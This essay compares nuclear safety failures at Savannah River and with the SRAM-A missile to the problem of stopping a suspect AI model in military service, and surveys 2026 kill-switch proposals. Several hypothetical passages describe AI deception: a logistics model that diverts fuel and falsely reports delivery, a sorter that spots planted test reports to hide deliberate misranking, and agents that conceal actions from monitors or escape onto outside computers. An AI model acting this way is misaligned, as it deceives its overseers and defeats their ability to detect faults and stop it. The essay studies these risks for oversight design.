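
### Ten days at the P reactor

On 7 August 1988 operators at Savannah River began to restart the P reactor after four months of work to protect it from earthquakes. They slowly withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons, to let the chain reaction sustain itself. An engineer from DuPont, which ran the site, had calculated the rod position at which this should happen, but the rods passed that position and the reaction did not start. It began about 50 minutes later with the rods much further out, so something in the reactor was absorbing far more neutrons than the engineer had expected.

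The operators told their supervisor, but nobody stopped to find the cause. According to Peach's 1988 GAO testimony, *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River*, the gap was about one and a half times as large as any in the site's history and nearly three times the gap that would force a commercial reactor to shut down if its operators could not explain it. If the absorbing material had suddenly disappeared, the power would have surged and damaged the reactor before anyone could stop it. The operators raised the power to 90% of the permitted level, but the reactor could not hold that level, and they shut it down at about 5 a.m. on 9 August.

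The main cause was helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and had built up from the decay of a large quantity of tritium left in the reactor for four months. The engineer had left out the helium and made other mistakes, and nobody at DuPont had checked his work. DuPont explained this to the department's local office that afternoon, and the office approved a restart the same day without checking the new analysis. The office learned six days later that the gap was twice as large as it had thought.

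The department's headquarters sent a safety team, which found that the staff would do the same again. On 15 August the team recommended a shutdown. The assistant secretary responsible for safety could order one only if he found a "clear and present danger". He told Peach he thought the situation met that test and had asked his staff to draft an order. The team believed headquarters had already decided to send DuPont a stern letter instead. Team members felt "backed in a corner" and withdrew their recommendation. The assistant secretary then dropped the order.

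The reactor kept running until 17 August, when DuPont received the letter and proposed a shutdown to deal with the complaints. The department agreed, which is the reverse of a state forcing a developer to continue. But the department's own safety officials had wanted a shutdown two days earlier and had persuaded themselves not to order one.

Peach concluded that nobody had been in danger. He was more worried that the operators had carried on without knowing what was wrong. Reviewers had recommended better training in 1981 and 1986, and clearer operating limits in 1986, but the site had postponed both in favour of "higher priority work". Representative Ron Wyden blamed contractors' fees, which he said often rewarded weapons production over safety (Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*).

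The other Savannah River reactors stayed off too, and by October some people feared for the nuclear stockpile. Herrington assured President Reagan that the department could still make bombs and planned to restart a reactor as early as late December, according to Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats*. No reactor restarted by then, and by 1990 the new contractor was proposing to restart one that September and the other two over the following months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990). Only the K reactor ran again, briefly, in 1992.

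The United States made no more tritium for its weapons until 2003. It could wait that long because the Cold War ended and it reused tritium from retired warheads. A stockpile that shrinks by 5.5% a year needs no new tritium. Nobody in 1988 could have counted on such large cuts, so the fear of a shortage was reasonable. But only about half a percent of the country's tritium would have decayed during a one-month shutdown, a small loss that was worth accepting to find out why a reactor was behaving abnormally.

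### The missile on the alert bombers

The SRAM-A was a short-range nuclear missile that American bombers carried from the 1970s. Some bombers stood fully armed beside runways, ready to take off within minutes. Crews practised by running to the aircraft and starting the engines with the missiles aboard. An engine fire or a collision could set off the conventional explosive inside a warhead and scatter its plutonium, and there was also some chance of a nuclear explosion.

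Engineers at Sandia, the government laboratory responsible for the electrical and mechanical parts of nuclear weapons, had an answer to part of this problem by 1972. Their system keeps stray electricity away from the detonators with two switches, called strong links. One closes only when it receives a code, and the other only when it senses motion that matches the weapon's flight. A third part, the weak link, fails early in a fire and disables the warhead. Each strong link should fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which was the limit the Pentagon set in 1968.

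In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned the government that older weapons aboard aircraft needed to be fitted with modern safety devices or retired. New bombs began to carry strong links, one such device, in 1977, but work on weapons already in the stockpile did not start until 1984. At the beginning of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had strong links. These figures appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University.

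In September 1980, an engine caught fire on a B-52 carrying SRAM-A missiles and hydrogen bombs during an alert exercise at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The fire burned for about three hours while a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The SRAM-A stayed on alert for almost ten more years.

The Drell panel's report suggests several reasons for the delay. The programme for improving old weapons had a limited budget and gave priority to making new ones. Officials also expected new models to replace the old ones soon, so each year they could reasonably decide against refitting a weapon that was about to be retired. When the replacement was delayed, they could make the same decision again. The SRAM-A's successor was still years away in 1989, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled it in 1991.

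The officials who should have pressed for safety were also in a weak position. The military service that used a weapon always chaired the two main committees reviewing it, and many members were officers whose careers depended on that service. The Energy Department's senior post for nuclear weapons had no permanent holder for more than three years. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which allowed military needs to limit safety.

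Making weapons safer sometimes did reduce their military capability. Some newer warheads used a less sensitive explosive that rarely goes off in a fire or crash, but it has only about two-thirds the energy of the ordinary kind, pound for pound. In 1983 the Navy kept the ordinary explosive in the warhead for its Trident II submarine missile. Switching to the safer one would have meant giving up one of eight warheads, about a tenth of the missile's range, or some explosive power. By contrast, the panel called strong links relatively simple and inexpensive, so the delay in fitting them is harder to defend.

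On 23 May 1990 the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories testified before a Senate committee. *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that Energy Department officials told the senators all the weapons were now safe, but that the directors' testimony undercut this claim. The directors unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A missile off alert aircraft, which seemed to surprise both the Energy Department and the Pentagon (Roanoke Times, 1990). Defence Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert the next month. The public hearing brought about this decision after 16 years of internal warnings from engineers had failed to. The end of the Cold War also helped, because by 1990 a surprise Soviet attack seemed much less likely.

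The departments did quickly modify some nuclear artillery shells after laboratories found a fault in them, and the Drell panel praised the response. The shells had a known repair that left the Army with a usable weapon, whereas the SRAM-A could be made safe immediately only by removing it from the bombers.

Defenders of the older weapons could cite their safety record, but it was only somewhat reassuring. Kidder noted in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report written at a congressman's request, that no accident had caused a nuclear explosion in 45 years. That record cannot rule out a 1% annual chance of such an explosion, which would be far too high. At that level of risk, the country would still have had a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one.

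### The cases compared

| | Windscale Pile No. 1 | Mayak, 1949 | Hanford N reactor | Savannah River P reactor | SRAM-A missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Stored energy in the graphite, fuel that could burn | Radiation from handling the uranium | An old reactor with no containment building | Operators could not explain its behaviour | Fire or crash could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion |
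| Who knew | Operators knew of the stored energy | Project leaders and engineers | The department and its reviewers | DuPont's staff, then the department | Sandia, then both departments |
| Who wanted a stop | Nobody senior, on the known record | Nobody, on the known record | Outside critics | The headquarters safety team, then DuPont | Sandia's engineers, later all three laboratory directors |
| Who decided | Atomic Energy Authority | Leaders under Beria | Energy Department | Energy Department and DuPont | Pentagon |
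| Reason for carrying on | Plutonium and tritium for bombs | Scarce uranium, the American lead | Plutonium for bombs | Tritium for warheads | Readiness for war, a replacement on the way |
| Harm | Contaminated farmland, perhaps 100 deaths or fewer | Very high radiation doses | No severe accident | None from the 1988 start-up | No accidental explosion or plutonium release |
| What ended it | The fire | The repair, after which the reactor ran until 1987 | A safety shutdown, then a plutonium surplus | DuPont's request after a stern letter | Public testimony |

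### How far the comparison holds for AI

DuPont ran the P reactor from day to day and could halt it, as a developer can halt its own training. Sandia's position with the SRAM-A was more like that of a developer whose model has been deployed on a classified network. Its engineers understood the weapon's safety devices better than anyone, but the Air Force had the missiles, so the engineers could only warn of the danger.

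DuPont decided in 1987 to give up its contract at Savannah River, and Westinghouse took over in 1989. The change had little effect on who controlled the reactors because the government owned them. A government might likewise own a copy of an AI model if a ministry had bought it outright.

The analogy is imperfect because reactors obey known physics, while nobody can fully explain what happens inside a large AI model. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Experts still disagree about what caught fire first at Windscale. At Savannah River, trained engineers forgot that tritium decays. The Drell panel reported that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown earlier two-dimensional ones to be inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than the designers had believed.

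Still, the nuclear engineers had better warning signs than AI researchers do. DuPont's engineer could predict where the control rods should be, and everyone in the control room could see that he was wrong. AI researchers have no comparable figure for how a sound model should behave, so an official could dismiss the evidence against Agent-4 in *AI 2027* much more easily than a misplaced control rod. Unlike graphite, a misaligned model might also behave well in tests and badly in service.

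This makes the burden of proof especially important. A commercial reactor had to stop if its operators could not explain such a gap, but a safety official at the Energy Department had to find a "clear and present danger" before he could stop the P reactor. The Drell panel thought those who called a weapon safe should have to prove it, because a lack of evidence of danger was not enough. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for internal alarms is closer to the commercial standard. Under a rule like the Energy Department's, officials would probably keep a suspect model running for a long time.

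A fault in an AI model can also be present in hundreds of places at once, whereas the Windscale fire contaminated land around one site and the danger there ended when the fire was put out. In the calculation behind Sandia's strong links, two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand accidents will both fail only once in a million, provided they fail for different reasons. If a ministry uses one copy of a model to check another, both may miss the same problem, so the second copy adds little protection.

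Stopping an AI system is in one respect easier than stopping a reactor, because a developer that pauses a training run often loses little but time. Savannah River needed years of repairs and retraining, and a pile full of stored energy remained dangerous even when it was off. An official in 1988 could fairly say that a short shutdown might become permanent, as it did. Officials have less reason to fear this with an AI pause, although even a short delay could put a developer behind a fast-moving competitor.

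The nuclear cases should have been easier to resolve than a dispute over a misaligned model, because the dangers were physical, the government employed many of the best experts, and for the SRAM-A those experts eventually agreed. It still took 16 years to get the missile off alert. An AI developer with weaker evidence and no official standing would probably have a harder time.

### Programmes that stopped sooner

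These cases are a biased sample of what defence ministries do. People remember Windscale because it burned and the SRAM-A because scientists criticised it in public. A weapon cancelled quietly after a bad safety review would get much less attention, which makes governments look more reckless than they are. But secrecy may also hide dangerous equipment that ran for years without an accident, and outsiders cannot tell which omission is larger.

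In the 1960s, Britain turned down a finished American warhead on safety grounds before anyone was hurt. It bought Polaris missiles from the United States for its submarines and considered using the American warhead, the W58. British safety authorities judged the W58 unsafe in several respects, so Britain fitted the missiles with a different warhead that combined an American design with a new British first stage. The US Navy kept the W58 in service until 1982. Neither decision proves that the W58 was too dangerous.

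Armed forces also ground aircraft fairly often. In May 2011 the US Air Force grounded all its F-22s, its most advanced fighters, because pilots were showing signs of oxygen shortage. It returned them to service more than four months later with extra precautions, still without knowing the cause. In 2012 two pilots said publicly that they did not want to fly the F-22. The Air Force later traced much of the trouble to a valve in the pilots' pressure vests.

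In both of these cases the armed forces had alternatives. Britain could build another warhead, and the Air Force had hundreds of older fighters. Britain could also replace Windscale's second pile with Calder Hall, and the United States could do without the Hanford reactor once the country had plenty of plutonium. Savannah River is a partial exception. Its reactors stopped while the government still wanted more tritium, but warheads already held enough for the time being. The Soviet Union had no such alternative in early 1949, when it had one plutonium reactor and no spare load of uranium.

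## Arrangements that would let a military system be stopped

In the nuclear cases, armed forces gave up dangerous equipment most readily when they had a replacement. Stopping a suspect AI model would take more than that, because the first person to notice the fault may be a supply officer or an engineer with no power over the model. The evidence has to reach someone who can stop the model, knows beforehand what counts as a reason to do so, and does not answer to the people running the programme. Even then, that person will hesitate if users have no fallback or a rival would gain an advantage.

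In the second half of 2026, American politicians and AI companies argued mostly about the narrower question of whether the law should require developers to have an off switch.

### The argument over kill switches

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before this Congress ends in January. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act,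 on 16 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

California may act sooner. In November an expert panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Federal law does not let a state run the armed forces, so such an order would almost certainly not apply to a model on a Pentagon network.

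OpenAI backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits in a letter to Newsom on 20 October, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same article reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant in a 4 November paper.

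Her description fits a hosted service fairly well, since a law would mainly make the developer prove that its existing controls work. But it fits a deployed copy badly if the developer is supposed to hold the switch, because the developer has no switch for that copy.

Somebody can always switch off a deployed copy. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a stop can act at many levels, from a single chip to a network connection, and that someone other than the developer may have technical control at that level. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, RAND's Michael Vermeer says that switching off a model in one building could be "trivially easy".

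An agent that has escaped onto other people's computers is much harder to stop. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. Backup power also kept data centres running in two recent incidents after they lost their grid connection. The Pentagon would not need a court's permission to turn off its own computers, so for a model that is still where the Pentagon installed it, the harder problem is getting someone to decide to shut it down.

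### Getting the evidence to someone who can act

In a letter of 2 September, OpenAI told members of Congress that it was developing monitoring that could shut down dangerous activity automatically, in addition to its internal alarms, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. These alarms can cover only the computers OpenAI monitors. The company also declined to give Representative Greg Casar the logs he had requested from the July attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders may get its conclusions without the evidence.

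Lieu's bill would give a developer 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to Homeland Security. The California panel wants to shorten the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither deadline helps if an incident occurs on a classified network and nobody tells the developer.

The House Armed Services Committee lists a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities among its subcommittee's proposals for the 2027 defence bill, along with a framework for deploying models rapidly. The reporting programme could carry a warning about a suspect model out of a military unit, but the warning would need to reach both the developer and an official who does not depend on the system. Congress can change or drop these proposals before it passes the final act.

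### Deciding beforehand what counts as a reason to stop

At Savannah River, the official with the power to order a shutdown could do so only after finding a "clear and present danger". Lieu's bill sets a lower threshold in one respect. An incident counts if a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, even if nobody has been hurt. It also counts if the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

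The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and early evidence of misalignment is quite likely to come from tests. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began during a test of an unreleased model. A developer that caught a model deceiving its testers could therefore have strong evidence of a fault but no incident that Homeland Security could act on.

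A ministry could write a more exact condition into its contract. Suppose staff add 20 urgent reports, whose contents they already know, to the report sorter's pile each day, and that a sound sorter misses one in a hundred of them while a faulty one misses one in ten. If the contract requires a stop whenever the sorter misses three or more in a day, a sound sorter will be stopped needlessly about once in a thousand days. A faulty one will have about a 93% chance of being stopped within a week.

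This works better for catching carelessness than deception. A model that could recognise the planted reports might rank them correctly and deliberately rank the real ones too low. The condition should therefore also cover evidence that staff find by accident, although that is harder to quantify.

### Who may order the stop

Lieu's bill would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, who would have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could also take the case to the D.C. Circuit.

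The secretary does not answer to the Pentagon and so is more independent than a programme manager judging his own system, though the secretary and the head of the Pentagon answer to the same president. The bill does not mention military systems, so it is unclear whether developers would have to be able to shut down a copy on a classified network. Such a requirement would conflict with the rule in NSPM-11 that no company may be able to disable a system that forces depend on. The bill also does not protect a developer that stops a model on its own initiative, or forbid another department from ordering the developer to keep the model running.

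Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the European Commission has been able to order a model off the EU market since August. That power does not cover purely military systems, which the AI Act exempts.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would cover the military. It would ban AI control of nuclear launches, restrict domestic surveillance and require strict human oversight of autonomous lethal force, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The defence secretary could waive the rule on lethal force, but only personally and in writing. That would make him easier to hold to account than an unnamed subordinate, though a classified annex could keep much of the explanation from the public. The bill was introduced in March and had made no progress by May. Like other restrictions on use, it would not help with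 a model that misbehaves while doing permitted work.

An independent decision-maker also needs independent evidence. Rif Saurous of METR told California legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies that hire them. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. In a military version, someone other than the programme office would need to choose who examines a suspect model.

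### A fallback for the users

Lieu's bill would require Homeland Security to consider steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version is probably the quickest replacement because staff already know how to use it. But it may have the same fault if the fault arose in training that both versions share.

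The 2026 defence act directs intelligence agencies to develop template contract terms that make software from different suppliers easier to combine. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the act doesn't require agencies to use those terms. An agency in a hurry can easily leave them out when only one supplier has a good enough model.

Part of switching models is easy. The program that gives a model its instructions and tools may be only a few dozen lines long, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today, and it can send its requests to a competitor's model instead. Nguyen was explaining why a rogue agent is hard to shut down, but the same flexibility would help a ministry that had already tested a second model for the job.

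### Some assurance about the rival

In September 2026, CBS News reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and expected the next exchange by November. Reuters reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government appears to have published rules for the channel or confirmed that that exchange took place.

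A channel between rival governments could work like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could tell Beijing that the agent was out of control and share what they knew before Beijing mistook the intrusion for an attack. That would make a suspect system less likely to start a war.

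It would be less useful to an official deciding whether to pause training. In the earlier calculation, that official worries about *q*, the chance that a rival overtakes during the stop, and a telephone call does not prove that the rival has stopped too. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI and used to work at the Pentagon, urged American negotiators on 2 November to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared. During a military crisis, a government would probably not tell its adversary that it had just lost its logistics software.

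### The supplier's switch as a weapon

Armed forces have good reason to refuse a switch that a supplier can operate from outside. An intruder who stole the company's credentials could turn off every copy at the start of an attack. The company might also change owners or give in to blackmail. An opinion article in CyberScoop makes a similar case against Lieu's bill and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a device with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in the 1990s.

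Allied forces, such as Britain's, that rely on an American model would also have to trust the US government, as well as the supplier, to keep it available. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how users in Britain lost Anthropic's newest models without warning when the June export controls led the company to disable them.

A remote switch could also hurt an honest supplier, because the supplier couldn't say that it has no way to reach the installed copies of its model. That was Anthropic's best answer to the Pentagon's claim that the company might sabotage Claude.

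The objection is weaker if the switch sits on the military's own network and only a person with a security clearance can operate it on site, or if operating it moves the work to a fallback instead of ending it. But even without access to a switch, an enemy could tamper with the data a sound model receives so that the model appears deceptive, leading a nervous military to turn it off.

### Three designs

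The supplier, the military or the two jointly could hold the power to shut down a military system. OpenAI's description of its February agreement partly resembles supplier control. The company said it deploys through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures and has security-cleared staff involved, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry* (2026). It did not say that it could suspend the service during an operation.

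Sharing the switch can mean that both parties must agree to stop the model, or that both must agree to keep it running. These two rules produce very different error rates. Suppose the supplier, which knows the model well but not the operation, would wrongly stop a sound model 10% of the time and leave a faulty one running 20% of the time. The military wants to keep the model running, so suppose it would wrongly stop a sound one 2% of the time and leave a faulty one running 50% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes the two parties' mistakes are independent.

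| Who can stop the model | Chance of stopping a sound model | Chance of leaving a faulty one running | What an enemy can do with one stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier alone | 10% | 20% | Stop the model from outside |
| Military alone | 2% | 50% | Stop the model, after getting into a military network |
| Both together | 0.2% | 60% | Nothing |
| Either one | 11.8% | 10% | Stop the model with either key |

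Requiring both the military and the supplier to agree on a stop almost eliminates false alarms and protects well against theft, but it leaves a faulty model running more often than military control alone. Letting either party stop the model has the opposite effect. The supplier's 20% also depends on someone showing it the evidence, which often would not happen on a classified network.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, could enforce the second kind of sharing. The think tank suggested AI chips that work only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If a supplier renewed a military licence every 30 days, for example, it could refuse to renew the licence for a faulty model, but it could cut off a unit during a battle only if the licence came up for renewal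 then. The model could also run for up to 30 days after the supplier found the fault. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology need hardening against attempts to bypass them.

NSPM-11 appears to rule out supplier control and allow military control. It is less certain whether the memorandum allows shared control, but a contract might comply if the government approved each supplier action in advance.

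### A logistics model during a crisis

Suppose a model on a classified network issues 600 orders a day to supply fuel, ammunition and spare parts to a fleet that must sail in three days. A supply officer notices that the model has recorded a fuel delivery that never reached the port. When she asks, the model replies that the port confirmed the delivery, but the logs contain no such message and show that the model diverted the fuel. This could be deception, an ordinary error or the work of an intruder.

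Under present arrangements, the officer tells her superior and the technical staff. The developer learns of her report if one of its cleared engineers works at the command and secrecy rules let that engineer call the office. OpenAI has cleared engineers at some commands. No published rule clearly requires anyone to tell the developer or the other commands using the model. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not apply to a logistics planner.

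The commander, or the official who authorised the software for the network, decides whether to stop the model. With three days left, they will probably keep it running and ask people to watch it closely. That may be the right choice if the fault affects only one delivery, but nobody has time to find out. Its replacement would be another supplier's model, if one is already connected to the supply databases, or the command's ten human planners.

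Lieu's bill would change little even if it were law. Concealing the diversion from the model's monitors would count as an incident, but the developer would have 15 days to report it, and the fleet would have sailed long before that deadline.

**The supplier can stop the model.** The engineer alerts the company, which checks whether other customers have seen similar behaviour. If it applied the 30-minute rule that OpenAI uses for its own work, it would stop the model within the hour, possibly without knowing that the fleet was about to sail. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel instructions it has sent to other systems, so trucks already on the road would carry on. The planners would have to find and recall the doubtful orders. Planning an order from scratch takes 20 minutes, so ten planners working 12 hours each could replace 360 of the day's 600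 orders.

**The military holds the switch.** This arrangement depends on preparation. If the command agreed on a stop condition beforehand, such as the system making a statement that is false according to the logs, a duty officer outside the logistics staff could apply it. The rules could also require a call to the developer the same day. Without such preparation, this design would work much like present arrangements. The commander would probably wait until the fleet had sailed before stopping the system, and other commands may not hear of the fault until later.

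**The developer and the military share control.** A sensible version would let either party restrict the model immediately, so that it could draft orders but not send them. Both would have to agree before shutting it down or restoring its full powers. If they disagreed for more than a day, an official outside the programme would decide. This could be the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who also reports to Congress.

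The engineer or the supply officer could then get the model restricted within an hour. Checking a drafted order takes five minutes, so the planners could check all 600 in 50 hours of work, well within the 120 they have. They would have to compare each order with the port's own records, because they no longer trust the model's account. Meanwhile, the developer could examine the logs and technicians could run the previous day's requests through a second model, and the fleet might still sail on time.

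This depends on having enough planners. If the command had cut its planning staff from ten to three, the remaining three could check only 432 of the day's orders and plan only 108 from scratch. The commander would then have a strong reason to keep the model running and to resist anyone else who could shut it down.
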